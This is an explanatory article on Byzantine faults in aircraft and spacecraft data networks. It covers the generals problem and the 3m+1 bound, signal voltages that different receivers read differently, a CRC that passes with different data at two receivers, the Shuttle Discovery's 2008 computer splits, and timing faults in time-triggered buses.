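# Byzantine faults in avionics and aerospace data networks

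## What a Byzantine fault is and why redundant computers must agree

A Byzantine fault presents different symptoms to different observers. In aircraft and spacecraft, the observers are mostly computers on a data network. Typically, a failing unit sends a message that one flight computer receives as a 1 and another as a 0. This matters because aircraft and spacecraft carry several computers for the same job, and protecting the vehicle from a failed computer depends on the healthy ones agreeing. In 2008, according to NASA's *Test Stories*, a cracked diode in a separate unit left all four main computers of a Space Shuttle in disagreement, although none was faulty.

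The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease, three computer scientists at the research institute SRI International, presented the problem as a story about an army. The problem arose from NASA-funded work on a computer for flying airliners.

### Several computers for one job

The Airbus A330, the subject of Daniels's *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?* (2022), has three primary flight control computers, and the Shuttle had four main computers. Vehicles like these carry several computers to achieve the reliability they need. *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024), a NASA guide for designers, lists holding the vehicle's attitude, releasing parachutes and triggering an abort among the jobs of a crewed spacecraft's electronics. If the electronics fail to perform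 one of these functions, or perform it wrongly, the crew can die.

The usual target is at most one failure in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), or about 114,000 years. *A Proposed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Voting Architecture Using Time-Triggered Ethernet* (Loveless, Fidi and Wernitznigg, 2017) gives that figure for "ultra-dependable" systems. *Murphy Was an Optimist*, a talk by Driscoll, an engineer at the avionics maker Honeywell, puts the usual requirement for safety-critical systems between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour. A computer with one chance in 100,000 of failing in a given hour has a failure rate ten thousand times too high. If three such computers fail independently, the chance that two fail in the same hour is about three in ten billion, which meets the target.

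The arithmetic holds only if one fault cannot bring down two computers. Designers therefore divide the hardware into fault containment zones (Hodson and colleagues call them "regions"). The parts inside a zone share a power bus, a clock signal or another resource through which one fault could reach them all, and the boundary keeps the damage from spreading beyond the zone. NASA counts any number of failures inside one zone as a single failure. If a spacecraft must survive *f* failures, its designers must spread any functions whose joint loss could kill the crew over at least *f* + 1 zones. A data link does not put two computers in the same zone if the interfaces isolate them electrically. This isolation can stop an overvoltage, but it has to let messages through, and it does not filter out bad ones.

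Voting, the choice of one value from several redundant copies, is the usual protection against bad messages. Suppose three channels (redundant computing paths that do the same job) calculate a rudder angle and get 5, 5 and 9 degrees. A majority vote yields 5, as does taking the middle value, so the 9 never reaches the rudder. Hodson and colleagues call this masking and distinguish it from detection, in which the system identifies the failed unit and shuts it off. There is not always enough time for detection. In one of their examples, faulty attitude control during docking leads to a collision in less than a minute. Many systems use both methods. The vote masks the bad value, and when one computer's data keep disagreeing with the rest, the others exclude it, which engineers call a vote-out.

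Voting works well against clean failures. If a computer falls silent, two good copies remain, and if it sends the same wrong number to everyone, it is outvoted. In both cases the voters start from the same set of values, so they reach the same result and exclude the same unit. Real hardware does not always fail this cleanly. In fault-tolerance theory, an ideal processor halts when it fails, lets the others detect that it has halted, and preserves its stored data. *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984) points out that real processors have none of these properties.

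When redundant computers vote by comparing outputs bit by bit, the healthy ones must produce identical bits, so they need identical inputs. But redundant sensors give slightly different readings, even when they are two accelerometers on the same airframe. If one computer uses a reading of 5.0 and another uses 5.1, their outputs can differ even though both are working correctly, and a bit-by-bit comparison cannot distinguish this from a failure. Every working computer must therefore receive exactly the same full set of readings, even while some computers are faulty. NASA's *FM Past Program*, an archived page on the agency's research into formal proofs of correctness, identifies this as the classic Byzantine problem.

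### Definitions and classes of fault

Driscoll and three co-authors defined two terms for designers in 2003. A Byzantine fault is "any fault that presents different symptoms to different observers", and a Byzantine failure is "the loss of a system agreement service due to a Byzantine fault".

A Byzantine fault does not always lead to a Byzantine failure. If a weak signal from a cabin thermometer shows as 20 degrees on one display and 24 on another, that is a Byzantine fault, but no agreement service is lost if no function needs the displays to match. If the same kind of signal goes to three flight computers that vote on their outputs, the vehicle can lose its control system. Driscoll doubts that designers can often count on a Byzantine fault being harmless, arguing that any working data link between redundant devices exists to support some kind of agreement. Even computers that run on separate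 clocks and never vote have to exchange data to keep their internal values from drifting apart.

Definitions of "Byzantine" vary. Hodson and colleagues apply "Byzantine failure" to any failure that different components observe differently, whether or not a service is lost. They also note that some designers call any arbitrary or erroneous output Byzantine. Driscoll objects to a similarly loose use of the word as a synonym for "bizarre". A computer that sends the same nonsense to every recipient has a symmetric fault, which a majority vote masks.

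NASA's classification sorts faults by two questions. One is whether all observers see the same thing (symmetric) or not (asymmetric). The other is whether the data are missing (omissive) or present but wrong in a way that the receiver cannot detect (transmissive). Data that are detectably wrong count as missing, because a receiver can throw them away; a message that fails its checksum is an example. Take a node, meaning any unit that sends or receives messages on the network, and let this node A try to send the value 5 to nodes B and C:

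| | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Omissive | B and C both receive nothing | B receives 5, C receives nothing |
| Transmissive | B and C both receive 7 | B receives 5, C receives 7 |

Both entries in the right-hand column are Byzantine faults. In the omissive one, no computer receives a false value, but B has one more number to vote on than C, so their votes can come out differently. Hodson and colleagues add timing faults, in which data arrives too early, too late or in the wrong order, either at every receiver or only at some. They also point out that asymmetry can arise from an undamaged message, because two computers with different internal states can interpret identical bits differently.

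A design that assumes the worst class for every fault needs the most hardware. As NASA's archived page describes, Thambidurai and Park therefore separated asymmetric, symmetric and benign faults and devised an algorithm that copes better with the less severe ones. Loveless and colleagues observe that satellite designers often ignore Byzantine faults because they judge the chance too low to justify the added complexity, and because the loss may be no worse than a missed photograph. Crewed spacecraft have more all-or-nothing events, such as parachute release, and less time to recover, so Loveless and colleagues hold that they must tolerate Byzantine faults.

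### From a flight computer to the generals

In a note on the SIFT project, Lamport recalls that NASA began to fund research on reliable flight computers once it became clear that computers would fly commercial aircraft. SIFT, short for Software Implemented Fault Tolerance, was SRI's part of that effort in the 1970s. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes a machine whose main processors were ordinary minicomputers. Several of them ran each task, and the system voted on the results of every cycle before using them. Software rather than special circuitry found the errors and reconfigured the system around them.

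A redundant computer needs its processors to agree on the time and on what the sensors read. The obvious method is for each processor to send its value to the others and for all of them to compute an average. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) explain in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that a faulty processor may report different values to different neighbours, which then compute different averages. The same NASA contract supported this rather abstract paper and the SIFT design study by Wensley, Goldberg and colleagues (1982).

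Pease and colleagues called the goal interactive consistency. There are *n* processors, of which at most *m* are faulty, and nobody knows which. Each holds a private value, such as a clock or sensor reading. After exchanging messages, each healthy processor must have a list with one entry per processor, and two conditions must hold:

1. All healthy processors have exactly the same list.
2. The entry for a healthy processor is the value which that processor really holds.

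The entry for a faulty processor can be any value, as long as every healthy processor records the same one. The processors do not have to identify which of them is faulty.

According to Lamport's note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, people generally assumed before the paper that a three-processor system could tolerate one faulty processor. He credits Shostak with proving this assumption wrong. Lamport says he did not invent the problem, since the SIFT team had formulated it before he came to SRI, though he had encountered it independently.

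Lamport added the generals later to publicize the problem, having seen how much attention the dining philosophers puzzle received and concluded that an important problem needed a good story. In his note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, he says the generals were at first Albanian, because he assumed no Albanian would be in a position to object, until his colleague Jack Goldberg pointed out that Albanians also lived outside Albania. In the published story, divisions of a Byzantine army surround a city, and their generals, who can communicate only by messenger, must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. Lamport and colleagues reduce this to one commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

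*Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus* (Wu, Yue et al., 2024) traces the research from SIFT through the Byzantine generals problem to the protocols that now run blockchains.

### Why three nodes are not enough

Suppose node A holds a value, 0 or 1, that nodes B and C need. A sends 1 to B and 0 to C. B then reports to C that it received a 1, and C reports to B that it received a 0.

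B receives a 1 directly from A and a report from C that A sent a 0. Either A is faulty and sent 1 to B and 0 to C, or A is healthy and sent 1 to both, and C is faulty and misreported it. B cannot tell which. If C is the faulty node, B must record A's true value, which is 1. Because B runs a fixed program, the same evidence must lead to the same result, so B also records 1 when A is the faulty node.

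The argument for C is the same with the digits swapped. C receives a 0 from A and a report of a 1 from B, which is what it would receive if A were healthy with the value 0 and B were faulty. So C has to record 0. If A is in fact the faulty node, then B and C are both healthy and follow the rules, but they record different values.

B and C cannot solve the problem by falling back on a fixed default, say 0, whenever their notes conflict. The default would keep them in agreement when A is faulty, but a faulty C could make B discard the true value of a healthy A by misreporting it, and condition 2 would fail. Exchanging more messages does not help either, as Pease and colleagues rigorously prove that the result holds even with unlimited rounds. Lamport and colleagues give an informal argument like the one above, but warn readers to distrust it because they had seen equally plausible "proofs"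 of false results in this field.

Tolerating *m* Byzantine faults requires at least 3*m* + 1 nodes, so one fault requires four nodes, two require seven, and three require ten. Lamport and colleagues derive this bound from the impossibility of tolerating one fault among three nodes. If a method let six nodes tolerate two faults, three computers could use it by each simulating two nodes. One faulty computer would then amount to two faulty nodes, which the method could tolerate, so three computers could tolerate one fault. Because that is impossible, no such six-node method exists. With 3*m* + 1 nodes, agreement is possible using *m* + 1 rounds of messages.

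Allowing flight computers to agree on values that are merely close does not remove the problem. Lamport and colleagues showed that three generals, one of them possibly a traitor, cannot guarantee even approximate agreement. Suppose a method could always bring the loyal generals' attack times within ten minutes of each other. A commander could then send one o'clock to mean "attack" and two o'clock to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who ended up with 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one with 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would copy the other's decision, or retreat if the other was also undecided. Two loyal lieutenants would never make opposite decisions, because their times would be at most ten minutes apart. The approximate method would therefore solve the exact problem, which three generals cannot do.

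The rule assumes that messages arrive as sent, that the receiver knows who sent them, and that a missing message can be detected, but that the sender has complete control over the content. A node that relays a value can therefore alter it undetected. If each message carries a signature that only its originator can produce, a relaying node can withhold a value but cannot change it undetected, and the 3*m* + 1 bound no longer applies. Lamport complains that most readers missed how simple such signatures can be. Against random hardware faults, a signature only has to withstand accidental corruption, not deliberate forgery.

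### Traitors and engineers

The story of traitorous generals made the problem famous, but it also made the problem easier to dismiss. Even the 1980 paper, which is more restrained, describes faulty processors that "may lie". Since circuits have no motive to deceive, an engineer could reasonably conclude that the subject concerned sabotage, or nothing real. Driscoll, Hall and colleagues wrote *The Real Byzantine Generals* (2004) to counter what they described as a common belief that the problem is a myth, and they suggested that describing it in human terms might be the source of that belief.

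The sceptics were partly right, because the impossibility proof concerns the worst case. Pease and colleagues wrote of a faulty processor that "plays its cards just right", and a random fault has no strategy. But a random fault can still cause the failure in the three-node example, where B and C worked correctly and the only fault was that A's value reached them in two versions. This can happen when two receivers read the same signal differently. Even rare faults of this kind can exceed a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a unit fails once in 100,000 hours and only one failure in a hundred is asymmetric, the result is one Byzantine fault in ten million hours, a hundred times more than the target allows.

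Knowledge of the problem spread unevenly. John Morgan, a former Boeing employee who came across the SRI work in 1986, told Lamport in 1997 that the builders of Boeing's passenger aircraft had known of the problem since 1986 and designed for it. He said that people working on Boeing's military aircraft, on the space station and at McDonnell Douglas still did not understand it in the late 1980s and early 1990s. This is one man's recollection, relayed by Lamport, who adds that he has no idea what Airbus knew.

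Driscoll's more general explanation is that designers rule out a failure as "not credible" when they have never seen it happen. Driscoll estimates that a typical designer, twenty years into a career, has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with real systems, almost none of it in the environment where those systems operate. It would take 200,000 such designers to accumulate a billion hours. Hodson and colleagues avoid the word "credibility" because they consider it too easily abused.

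## Weak signals that receivers read differently, and the Space Shuttle cases

In the three-node example, B and C received different values from A. A single signal can cause this if its voltage lies between the levels for 0 and 1, because two healthy receivers can then read the same voltage as different bits. Weak or distorted signals caused sets of four healthy Space Shuttle computers to disagree at least twice, once in a laboratory and once on the launch pad.

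### A voltage between 0 and 1

A digital circuit represents a bit as a voltage. A logic chip's data sheet gives two limits for each input, VIL and VIH. A voltage below VIL counts as a 0, and a voltage above VIH counts as a 1. In the 5-volt TTL family of chips, the limits are 0.8 and 2.0 volts. Each input switches from 0 to 1 at a single threshold, but the manufacturer guarantees only that this threshold lies between the two limits.

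Driscoll calls a signal in that gap "½". He notes that the gap can be wider than the range for a valid 0 or a valid 1, and in the TTL example it is wider than the range for a 0. A receiver's threshold depends on manufacturing tolerances, supply voltage, temperature, shifts in the ground level, interference from nearby signals and accumulated stress on the part. Two receivers of the same type on the same wire might therefore switch at 1.3 and 1.5 volts. If a failing transmitter puts out 1.4 volts, the first receiver reads a 1 and the second reads a 0. Both receivers meet their specifications, and neither detects an error.

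A healthy transmitter also passes through the gap when it changes from 0 to 1, but it does so quickly, and receivers sample the signal after it has settled. A fault can leave the signal in the gap. In one of Driscoll's examples, the fault is in a chip whose low spots were filled with metal, as manufacturers sometimes do to make the surface flat. If the insulation around the metal fails, a large block of it becomes attached to a signal line and acts as a capacitor, which slows every change of voltage on that line. The chip still barely works, and it may fail only at certain temperatures or supply voltages. A test at less than full speed may not reveal the problem.

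Engineers commonly assume that a broken output sticks at 0 or at 1. Driscoll describes a customer who made this assumption and relied on transformers to stop faults from spreading between two boxes. In a laboratory test, an input stuck at one value. The driver chip's protection circuit reacted to the steady current into the transformer as if it were a short circuit, and repeatedly switched the chip off and on. This put a 174-kilohertz signal on the link, which could have brought down the second box. Driscoll's team had added a circuit to block arbitrary noise, although the customer's assumption implied it was unnecessary.

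### Why later logic does not always remove a ½

Logic gates clean up many weak signals, but not all of them. Every gate is an amplifier, and near its threshold a small change at the input produces a large change at the output. Suppose each gate multiplies a signal's distance from the threshold by ten. A signal 0.2 volts above the threshold comes out 2 volts away from it, which is a clean bit. A signal 0.01 volts above the threshold needs a second gate, and one 0.001 volts above needs a third. Each extra gate makes the range of input voltages that produce an unclear output ten times narrower, but no number of gates eliminates it. A flip-flop, the circuit that stores one bit, can also hover between its two states after sampling a signal near the threshold, and then settle in either.

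The more serious flaw in the objection is that amplification often happens after the signal has branched out to several receivers. Suppose that B's input circuit turns the 1.4 volts into a perfect 1 and C's turns it into a perfect 0. Both circuits have worked as designed, but B and C now disagree, and no later circuit can detect from their clean signals that the input was doubtful. Amplification prevents this disagreement only if it happens before the signal branches, which is the idea behind filtering.

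A gate is certain to block a ½ only when its other inputs determine the output. In a two-input AND gate, if the other input is 0, the output is 0 whatever the ½ input does. If the other input is 1, the output follows the ½ input. A three-input majority voter behaves similarly.

| Gate | Other inputs | Output when the remaining input is ½ |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | may be ½ |
| OR | 1 | 1 |
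| OR | 0 | may be ½ |
| Majority of three | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Majority of three | 1 and 0 | may be ½ |
| XOR | 0 or 1 | may be ½ |

The voter therefore reliably masks a ½ from one channel as long as the other two agree. If the doubtful signal comes from a sensor that feeds all three channels, it may cause the healthy channels to disagree, and the voter then cannot mask the ½.

The last gate in the table, XOR, outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Changing either input always changes the output, so an XOR gate never masks anything. Circuits that calculate error-detecting codes consist largely of XOR gates.

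### A CRC that passes at two receivers with different data

Most data networks attach such a code, usually a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), to every message. The transmitter treats the bits of the message as the coefficients of a polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial and appends the remainder. The arithmetic uses only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. Data and remainder together form a codeword, which the fixed polynomial divides exactly. The receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if the remainder is not zero.

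An error goes undetected when it turns one valid codeword into another. The smallest number of wrong bits that can do this is the code's Hamming distance. Koopman, Driscoll and Hall (2015), in *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, advise engineers to choose a code whose Hamming distance exceeds the number of errors they expect. They say the advice applies only if errors in operation really are random and independent of one another. Errors from a transmitter that drives its output too weakly do not meet this condition, because a single cause can affect many bits in the same way.

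Lee Pike, a computer scientist who worked on a NASA-sponsored project to monitor safety-critical systems, gives a small example of what can go wrong with an 11-bit message and the 5-bit CRC that protects short control packets on USB connections. A faulty transmitter leaves two data bits and one CRC bit at ½. Receiver A reads all three as 0, and receiver B reads them as 1. In the table, a question mark stands for ½.

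| | Data | CRC |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1?11011?011 | ?1001 |
| Read by A | 10110110011 | 01001 |
| Read by B | 11110111011 | 11001 |

As ordinary binary numbers, A's data are 1459 and B's are 1979. Both messages pass the check. The fixed polynomial for this code is x⁵ + x² + 1, which AFF3CT's *CRC parameters*, a page from the manual of a coding software package, lists as 0x05, leaving the leading x⁵ implicit. Dividing A's sixteen bits by this polynomial leaves no remainder. Counting the bit positions from the right, starting at 0, the two readings differ in positions 14, 8 and 4, so their difference is

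x¹⁴ + x⁸ + x⁴ = x⁴(x¹⁰ + x⁴ + 1) = x⁴(x⁵ + x² + 1)².

The last step holds because the cross terms in the square appear twice and 1 + 1 = 0. The polynomial therefore divides the difference, and since it also divides A's codeword, it must divide B's.

At this message length the code has a Hamming distance of three, so it detects any one or two wrong bits but can miss three. The three doubtful bits can be read in eight ways, and only two of these, all 0s and all 1s, produce valid codewords. If the three bits have the same voltage, a receiver whose threshold is above that voltage reads them all as 0, and one whose threshold is below it reads them all as 1. Both then accept the message but hold different data. If the two receivers instead read each doubtful bit at random, the chance of this outcome would be 1 in 32.

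The third ½ has to fall on the right CRC bit, and the two doubtful data bits can cause it to do so. If they are both 0, the correct CRC is 01001, and if they are both 1, it is 11001, so only the first bit differs. A transmitter that calculates the CRC from data bits that are already doubtful can pass a ½ on to this bit, because the XOR gates in the calculation do not block it.

Driscoll and his co-authors named this a Schrödinger's CRC, after the physicist's cat that is both alive and dead. Pike returns to the subject in *"Schrodinger's Probability" for Error-Checking Codes*, which explains that a CRC makes it less likely that two receivers will accept different data, but cannot rule it out. The probability is hard to calculate for a real device because it depends on which bits a fault weakens and by how much. A cautious designer can assume that every transmitter failure produces such a message.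 Under that assumption, if the unit fails once in 100,000 hours, the CRC contributes nothing towards a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. More optimistic figures require evidence about the actual faults. In *Coverage and the Use of Cyclic Redundancy Codes in Ultra-Dependable Systems*, Paulitsch, Black and colleagues (2005) warn that some systems use CRCs in ways that break the usual assumptions, so predictions of their dependability are too optimistic.

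Even a code that detected every error would solve only part of the problem. Suppose B reads the doubtful bits correctly but A misreads one. A detects the error and discards the message, as it should. B then has a value and A has none, which NASA classifies as an asymmetric omissive fault. Error detection protects a receiver from false data but does not show whether the other receivers accepted the message, a problem that the Shuttle's computers ran into.

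### The Shuttle's rule for assigning blame

The Shuttle carried five identical computers. Four ran the same primary software during ascent and entry, while the fifth ran a separate backup program, according to *Shuttle Architecture and Identical Inputs* (Cox, 2007), a presentation from the contractor United Space Alliance. The vehicle had to remain fully operational after one failure and safe after two. After one of the four computers failed, a two-out-of-three vote among the rest could identify the second to fail.

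The design relied on all four computers receiving identical inputs. Many of these inputs came from boxes called multiplexer/demultiplexers, which collected readings from sensors around the vehicle and sent them to the computers over shared data buses. One computer commanded each bus and the others listened to the same transfer, so all four depended on one transmission from one box. In slides on later NASA designs, Loveless identifies this arrangement, in which a single source feeds several receivers, as the place where Byzantine fault tolerance matters.

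The Shuttle's designers knew that the computers had to accept or reject the same inputs. Separate buses between the computers carried reports of input problems, and the software used these reports to decide what had failed. If several computers reported an error, the software attributed it to the bus or the box at the other end, and in most cases the computers stopped using that source after two consecutive errors. If only one computer reported an error, the software attributed it to that computer, which had to leave the set after two consecutive errors. Shuttle engineers called an error of this second kind a "non-universal I/O error", an input or output error that not every computer experienced.

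The Shuttle's rule always attributed the fault to the receiver, which is sensible if receivers are the parts that fail. When three of four receivers get a message and the fourth does not, a defect in the fourth is an obvious explanation. But a box that transmits too weakly produces the same evidence, because the least sensitive receiver loses the message first. The evidence available to B in the three-node example was ambiguous in the same way.

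### The wrong resistors

Driscoll reports that single Byzantine faults on a Shuttle data bus, with different causes, led to the loss of the four-computer set several times. The earlier of the two cases he describes happened in a laboratory, probably in the 1980s, and involved no broken part.

A data bus needs a resistor at each end to absorb the signal. Unless the resistance equals the cable's characteristic impedance, part of the signal reflects back along the cable. For a resistance R and a characteristic impedance Z, the reflected fraction of the voltage is (R − Z)/(R + Z), so a resistor with three times the correct resistance reflects half the voltage. The outgoing and reflected waves add up at points along the cable called antinodes and partly cancel at points called nodes. In this example, the signal is 1.5 times its normal strength at an antinode and half its normal strength at a node.

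A technician had fitted terminating resistors of the wrong value. By chance, two of the four computers were connected at nodes and the other two at antinodes. The computers split two against two, which a majority vote cannot resolve. NASA calls the disagreement irreconcilable and considers it lucky that the incident happened in a laboratory.

Under the rule that Cox describes, an error reported by two computers should have counted against the bus, where the fault lay. Neither NASA nor Driscoll explains why it did not. The software may have worked differently in the 1980s, or the two computers at the nodes may not have lost the same messages at the same moment.

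### The cracked diode in Discovery

The second case happened on a real vehicle, the Shuttle *Discovery*. It left the assembly building for launch pad 39A on 3 May 2008 and lifted off on mission STS-124 on 31 May, according to NASA's fact sheet *STS-124*. On 13 May, technicians on the pad were loading hypergolic propellants, which ignite on contact with each other. At 12:12 GMT, computer 4 fell out of agreement with the other three. Three seconds later, computer 2 did the same.

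Chris Bergin covered the investigation as it unfolded for the website NASASpaceflight.com. His *ISS is GO for STS-124 pending Soyuz latest* (2008) reported that the team halted the propellant work and suspected FA2 ("flight aft 2"), one of the multiplexer/demultiplexers in the rear of the vehicle. Engineers could replace FA2 or a computer at the pad, but a fault in the data bus might have forced the whole stack back to the assembly building. After a management board approved the work on 14 May, they removed FA2 overnight and fitted a replacement the next day. *STS-124* reported that they were then certain FA2 had caused the splits but did not yet know why it had failed. They had found a scratch on the plate that cooled the unit, but judged it too small to matter.

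The cause was a cracked diode, a component that lets current flow in only one direction, in the circuit that connected FA2 to the bus. Microscope photographs show that the crack ran perpendicular to the current and cut across its entire path. Two conductors separated by a narrow gap form a capacitor, which blocks steady current but passes some of a changing signal, so the diode had in effect become a capacitor. Driscoll asks how many failure analyses consider that possibility.

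In Driscoll's recording of the bus, the first bits of each message from FA2 were much too small because a capacitor takes time to charge, and the later bits grew along its charging curve. The Shuttle's bus used Manchester encoding, which represents each bit as a swing between two voltages, so a receiver may not register a swing that is too small. Whether a computer registered the first bits depended on the sensitivity of its receiver and on how much the signal had weakened in the cable. The bad messages came 25 times a second, the same rate at which the flight software ran its most critical tasks. Two consecutive errors, enough to remove a computer from the set, could therefore occur within 40 milliseconds of each other.

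As the crack widened, the first bits grew weaker. NASA infers from the order of events that computer 4 had the least sensitive receiver and computer 2 the next least sensitive. The following table illustrates this with invented figures for the strength of the first bit and the minimum strength each receiver needs, both as a percentage of normal.

| Strength of first bit | Computer 4 (needs 24%) | Computer 2 (needs 20%) | Computer 3 (needs 15%) | Computer 1 (needs 13%) |
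|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | receives | receives | receives | receives |
| 22% | misses | receives | receives | receives |
| 18% | misses | misses | receives | receives |
| 14% | misses | misses | misses | receives |
| 10% | misses | misses | misses | misses |

Driscoll calls this a sliding failure. A part that deteriorates gradually has to pass through the range where receivers differ, while one that fails instantly skips it, so Byzantine behaviour is more likely than the width of that range suggests. A sudden, complete failure of the diode would have done less damage, because all four computers would have lost FA2's messages together and applied the rule to identify FA2 as faulty, and the whole set would have stayed in operation.

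### Two accounts of the last split

The sources agree that computer 4 dropped out first, leaving a 3-1 split, and that computer 2 followed three seconds later, making it 2-1-1. They describe what came next differently. NASA later wrote that the remaining two computers disagreed during troubleshooting, and described the outcome as a 1-1-1-1 split, or complete disagreement. Bergin, writing that week, calls the event a 2-1-1 split, but he also reports that engineers then switched off computers 2 and 4 and had the other two read a status register, a small memory in which FA2 records its self-test results. This read made computer 3 drop out of the set. The engineers ran computer 1 alone for a while to gather more data, then powered down the vehicle.

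The two versions are consistent. "2-1-1" describes the vehicle before anyone intervened, and "1-1-1-1" is the cumulative result of all the splits. Only two computers were running when the last split occurred, so four working computers never all disagreed with one another at once. According to the record, one faulty box broke up the entire set in three steps, although all four computers were healthy.

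The later accounts are not independent of each other or of the news reports. Driscoll edited a 2012 version of NASA's page, and that page cites two of Bergin's articles. Bergin's report from the time is therefore the better source for the sequence of events, but the later accounts add photographs of the crack and recordings of the signal as evidence of the physical cause. NASA's page also states that the split forced a halt to the launch countdown, but the operation that stopped was propellant loading, 18 days before launch.

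### How the vote-out rule spread the damage

In November 2008, before the next Shuttle flight, managers reviewed a 51-page presentation on the failure. *STS-126* (Bergin, 2008) quotes the presentation's conclusion that the system's response was "nominal and per design". NASA wrote on its later page that the algorithms for detecting and isolating faults "were not correctly designed to handle Byzantine faults". Both statements are true because the software followed its rule exactly, but the rule was wrong for this kind of fault.

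The Shuttle had four primary computers so that it could survive the failure of two. A single faulty diode used up that margin in three seconds, although it damaged none of the computers.

The first exclusion also made the second more likely. Only computer 4 had reported errors from FA2 at first, so the software treated computer 4 as faulty and excluded it. When computer 2 began to report errors from the same box, two of the four computers had reported them, which should have pointed to a fault in FA2. But the rule considered only the computers still taking part in the exchange. Because computer 4 was out, computer 2 appeared to be the only one with a problem, and the software excluded it too.

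According to Cox, an excluded computer continued to command the same buses as before, because the software did not reassign buses automatically. In flight, computers that no longer shared the same data could have kept sending commands to different parts of the vehicle. FA2 had a second port on another bus, but the computers switched to it only when someone requested it.

Driscoll concludes that any mechanism by which computers exclude one another is inherently dangerous, because a single bad sender can cause it to exclude healthy units. He prefers units that shut themselves down, which is one reason for building self-checking pairs. On its page, NASA likewise advises engineers to pay less attention to the crack than to the logic that responded to it; replacing every diode would not have corrected the wrong resistors.

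The argument for continuing to fly relied partly on how rarely the part failed. According to the November presentation, there had been 17 failures of this type of diode across all manufacturers and production batches, and because the boxes were on whenever the vehicle had power, a failure was more likely on the ground than in flight. This argument is fair for the diode but weaker for the vote-out rule, because any weak sender could trigger that rule.

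The presentation also relied on the backup computer. According to the NASA training workbook *Data Processing System Principles and Interfaces* (Erminger and O'Roark, 1987), the crew had to engage the backup if the four primary computers split four ways during ascent or entry. The primaries would then halt, and the backup, a fifth computer, would take control of the vehicle.

Driscoll thinks engaging the backup probably would not have helped, but gives no reason. The backup would have received FA2's messages over the same bus, through a receiver with its own threshold, and could have lost the same messages. But a computer that runs alone cannot be excluded by other computers. The data losses that ruled out the backup, as listed in the workbook, were all pairs of failures, so the loss of FA2 alone would not have ruled it out. The backup might therefore have worked, provided the crew engaged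 it in time. According to the workbook, control could be lost very quickly while the solid rocket boosters were firing, and the crew probably could not fly the vehicle by hand during the first 90 seconds.

### Why four computers could have been enough

According to NASA, four computers provided enough redundancy to tolerate a Byzantine fault, had the algorithms been right. The 3*m* + 1 rule supports this. FA2 counts as a node because it was the sender, so the system had five nodes, one more than the four needed to tolerate a single fault.

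The computers would have had to share what they received before acting on it. Suppose FA2 sends a reading of 5, and computers 1, 2 and 3 receive it while computer 4 receives nothing. Each computer sends its result to the others, including computer 4's record that it received nothing. All four then hold the same list: 5, 5, 5, nothing. They take the majority value, 5, and computer 4 keeps working with the same data as the rest.

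Three seconds later, computer 2 also misses the message, and the list becomes 5, nothing, 5, nothing. There is no majority, but all four computers still hold the same list, so any fixed rule for ties gives them the same answer. They might all use the 5, or all ignore FA2. The two-against-two split in the laboratory would also have ended in agreement.

The method also works when a computer is at fault instead of the sender. If FA2 is healthy and computer 4 falsely reports a 9, each of the other computers has its own 5 and two more from its healthy partners, which outvote the 9. The method doesn't require identifying whether the sender or a receiver has failed, which the Shuttle's rule did incorrectly. The Shuttle's computers already exchanged reports of input errors over the buses between them. Computer 4's report about FA2 reached the others this way, and the software treated it as evidence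 against computer 4.

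## Messages sent slightly too early or too late

Even if every bit in a message is clean, two healthy receivers can disagree on whether it arrived at the right time, which many safety-critical networks require. European researchers observed this in the early 2000s when they irradiated a communication chip meant for cars and aircraft. In several of their tests, one faulty chip brought down the whole network.

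### Time slots and receive windows

If two nodes on a shared bus transmit at once, they garble each other's messages. Engineers can prevent this by giving every node its own time slot, a method called time-division multiple access. Kopetz and Bauer describe such a network in *The Time-Triggered Architecture*. Its designers fix the schedule before the system starts, and every node's controller holds its own timetable. Node A sends in its slot, then B, then C, and after the last node has sent, the next round begins.

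The schedule satisfies two assumptions of the 3*m* + 1 rule, because the slot in which a message arrives identifies the sender and an empty slot reveals a missing message. The schedule requires all nodes to keep the same time, but there is no master clock. Each node has its own oscillator and corrects its clock by measuring how early or late the other nodes' messages arrive. The corrections keep the clocks close together but never identical. Kopetz and Bauer point out that an event can always fall just after one clock ticks and just before another does, so two healthy nodes may record different times for it.

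A receiver therefore needs some tolerance. In an example from *A Membership Agreement Algorithm Detecting and Tolerating Asymmetric Timing Faults* (Sivencrona, Persson and Torin), the receiver accepts a message that starts less than 20 microticks before or after the expected moment. A microtick, the smallest step of a node's clock, lasted 100 nanoseconds in the hardware tested in Blanc Clavero's 2004 doctoral thesis from Valencia, *Validación de la arquitectura TTA mediante inyección física de fallos*.

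Suppose a faulty node A transmits 20 microticks early. B's clock is 3 microticks fast, so the message is 17 microticks early by B's clock, and B accepts it. C's clock is 3 microticks slow, so the message is 23 microticks early by C's clock, and C rejects it. If A transmitted 20 microticks late instead, C would accept the message and B would reject it.

A diagram in *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz, 2004) shows that a correct receiver must accept every message inside the specified time window, but its actual window may extend a little further. A slightly-off-specification fault puts a message into this margin, where some receivers accept it and others reject it, even though they all meet their specifications. Kopetz gives the example of a car with electronic brakes, which turns if the two left wheels accept a late braking command and the two right wheels reject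 it.

### Why tighter clocks do not remove the edge

In the example with B and C, the clocks differ by 6 microticks, so the two nodes disagree about any message that arrives within a 6-microtick band at each edge of the window. Better synchronisation narrows this band. How much that lowers the probability of a split is unknown, because it depends on when faulty transmitters send. If their timing errors were spread evenly over a wide range, halving the band would halve the probability. But a corrupted clock register can make a node send early by the same amount in every round, and if that puts its messages inside the band, the split recurs every round.

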